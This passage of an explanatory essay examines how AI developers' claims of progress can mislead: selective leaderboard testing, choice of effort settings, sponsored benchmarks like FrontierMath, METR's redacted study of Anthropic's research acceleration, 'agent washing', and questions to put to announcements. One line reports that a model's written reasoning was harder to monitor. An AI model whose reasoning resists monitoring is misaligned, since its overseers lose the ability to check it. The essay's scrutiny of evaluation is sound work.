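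The leaderboard's operators defended private testing as a way for developers to find out which version people prefer. This is reasonable if the versions really differ and the developer releases the one it tested. New votes after the release will then gradually remove the part of the score that came from luck. Meta, however, advertised the high ranking of an experimental version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, while the version people could download ranked far lower.

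Developers can select among an agent's results, as they can on Chatbot Arena, which ranks conversation. OpenAI states that the September scores for GPT-6 Astra are the highest at any effort setting. This is probably why OpenAI's page gives the model's ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9%, from a lower setting, while Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* gives 98.6%, the result at maximum effort.

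Funding can give a developer another advantage. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath, up from about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI, which had built the benchmark, disclosed only then that OpenAI had paid for it and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material, and later conceded that it should have been more open about the arrangement. In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10%.

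None of this proves that OpenAI cheated. The public version was a different model from the one in the announcement, and OpenAI had probably allowed more computing for the announced result. Hard problems written by experts also need funding. Disclosing the sponsorship at the start and keeping a set of problems hidden from the sponsor would have taken little effort and avoided most of the suspicion.

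### METR's study at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR estimated that development at Anthropic had become about twice as fast. It based this estimate on much better access than outsiders normally get. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff examined the company's data on training, computing and unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's overall estimate covers only well-specified tasks and has a wider range. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to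 Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

The estimate depends on models that only Anthropic has. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier figure of 1.7, and METR explained that its own figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

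The estimated acceleration also depends on the baseline period, 2023 to 2025. METR warned that Anthropic's progress in those years may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal rate was a quarter higher, its recent progress would be about 1.5 times normal rather than 1.9. METR also gave reasons it might have underestimated the acceleration, such as further automation of research.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the key evidence, so readers cannot weigh these possibilities properly. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to disclose that they depended on redacted material, and it did both. It acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. By contrast, Sato wrote that the redactions in METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 had not affected that report's conclusions.

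Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is also a safety argument, since faster progress elsewhere could worsen the risks METR worries about. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason contributed, because both would justify the same redactions.

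Anthropic's incentives could push the estimate in either direction. Investors may like to hear that development has doubled in speed, but Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and crossing it could bring new obligations. thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks the company has already crossed it. KSL reports that METR also reviewed Anthropic's public risk report from August and found that it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

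Outside reviewers can work under different terms. In October, in an arrangement separate from the November study, Anthropic gave six METR employees access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six employees can publish without prior approval, and that Anthropic can redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data and certain details of model architecture. METR may also say whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

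UA.News' *Anthropic відкрила шістьом дослідникам METR доступ рівня співробітників* describes three levels of access that Anthropic gives evaluators. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. A favourable report from such an evaluator is weaker evidence, because readers don't know whether Anthropic would have allowed an unfavourable one.

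### "Agent", "coworker" and "intern"

Vendors can suggest progress by renaming products, without measuring anything. In June 2025, the consultancy Gartner accused software vendors of "agent washing", or relabelling chatbots, assistants and older automation tools as agents without adding much ability to act. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors selling agents sold genuine ones. It also predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027.

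The charge of relabelling is plausible, since "agent" has so many definitions that a vendor can usually find one that fits its product. But Gartner's figure of 130 is hard to check because its announcement didn't list the vendors. Gartner also has a commercial interest in the matter, since it sells advice to confused buyers. A relabelled product isn't necessarily bad, because a fixed workflow may be more reliable and cheaper for a routine job. A buyer can ask what the product decides on its own at each step, and what it did last year under its old name.

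Job titles imply more than "agent" does. Anthropic sells a product called Claude Cowork, and OpenAI calls its research system an "automated research intern". People expect a coworker to remember last month's decisions, ask when something is unclear and take responsibility for mistakes. They expect an intern to attempt most kinds of junior work and improve over a few months. OpenAI defines its intern much more narrowly, covering only well-defined research tasks of a few days. The success rates of OpenAI's agents also vary more between activities than a manager would expect from one person.

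Developers can fairly argue that a familiar job title helps customers decide how to use a system. Customers can infer from "intern", for example, that somebody should check the work. But when a company changes a system's title from "intern" to "researcher", the change might reflect a new definition as much as a better system.

### How far the criticism goes

Commercial pressure also discourages exaggeration, because a firm can try two models on its own tasks and move to the better one, often with little effort. OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra's writing was more direct and had less filler, but Every's staff called the model a real step back for writing. thezvi quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceding at launch that the company had more work to do on making the models "nice to work with".

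Customers quickly notice awkward writing and high bills, but they may miss faults that appear months later, and they cannot check claims about the pace of research inside a company. Customer quotations in a launch announcement also provide little check on the developer's claims, since the developer chose the quotations.

Some of those customers also make benchmarks. Cognition, which created FrontierCode, and the legal-software company Harvey praised GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's September launch page. The page also quoted ARC Prize and an Epoch AI staff member. This is a reason to ask how independent the benchmarks are, but it is weak evidence of bias. Cognition and Harvey build products on these models, so they would hurt their own businesses if a benchmark led them to choose the wrong one.

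Developers publish unflattering results too. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and the company's audits found serious faults in a benchmark it had helped create. On AA-AnalystAgent, a test of financial analysis, OpenAI reported that Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts, although a single-attempt score would have been at least as high. Such disclosures make a company's other figures more credible, but they tend to appear in long technical documents rather than in the headlines, where the favourable figures appear.

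Independent evaluators also have interests. METR takes donations and, according to its *Featured Research*, accepts no payment for assessing risks from AI models, but it relies on developers for access and tokens. An evaluator might soften its criticism to keep that access, though METR's public record so far shows little sign of this. In May 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on evidence that the public could not see.

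Evaluators' choices can change a ranking even when no developer is involved. At launch, Artificial Analysis scored GPT-6 Astra level with GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Six days later, it scored Astra level with Fable and six points ahead of Sol. A company could honestly quote either result, though the most likely reason for the difference is a change in the index, since one model would not ordinarily improve that fast.

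Critics have something to gain or lose too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had several authors from Cohere, whose models competed on the leaderboard it criticised. A benchmark's creators get more attention when leading models fail it, and a commentator known for doubting AI progress may lose readers by changing their mind. These interests are good reasons to check a claim, but they don't make it false. For example, anyone could check how many private versions Meta tested, regardless of who raised the issue.

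### Questions for an announcement

Suppose the example agent's developer announces "a digital coworker that works for ten hours and does an engineer's job at a sixth of the cost". All of this could be loosely true if the agent once ran for ten hours and charges $40 for an attempt at a task that costs $240 by hand. A buyer, journalist or regulator could ask:

- What does the product decide for itself, and how does it differ from what the company sold last year?
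- Do the ten hours measure the agent's running time or the time a person would need? How many runs lasted that long, and how many ended in acceptable work?
- What share of ordinary first attempts succeeds, and who decided what counted as success?
- Does the cost include specifying, checking and redoing the work?
- Did the rival run on the same tasks, on the same date, and at a setting that its users would choose?
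- Which benchmarks and competitors from the company's last announcement are missing from this one, and why?
- How many versions, harnesses and settings did the company try before it chose this result?
- Who paid for the test, who could see the tasks, and who could have stopped publication?
- What evidence did the company withhold, and would the conclusion survive without it?
- What result would have led the company to say that its agent had not improved?
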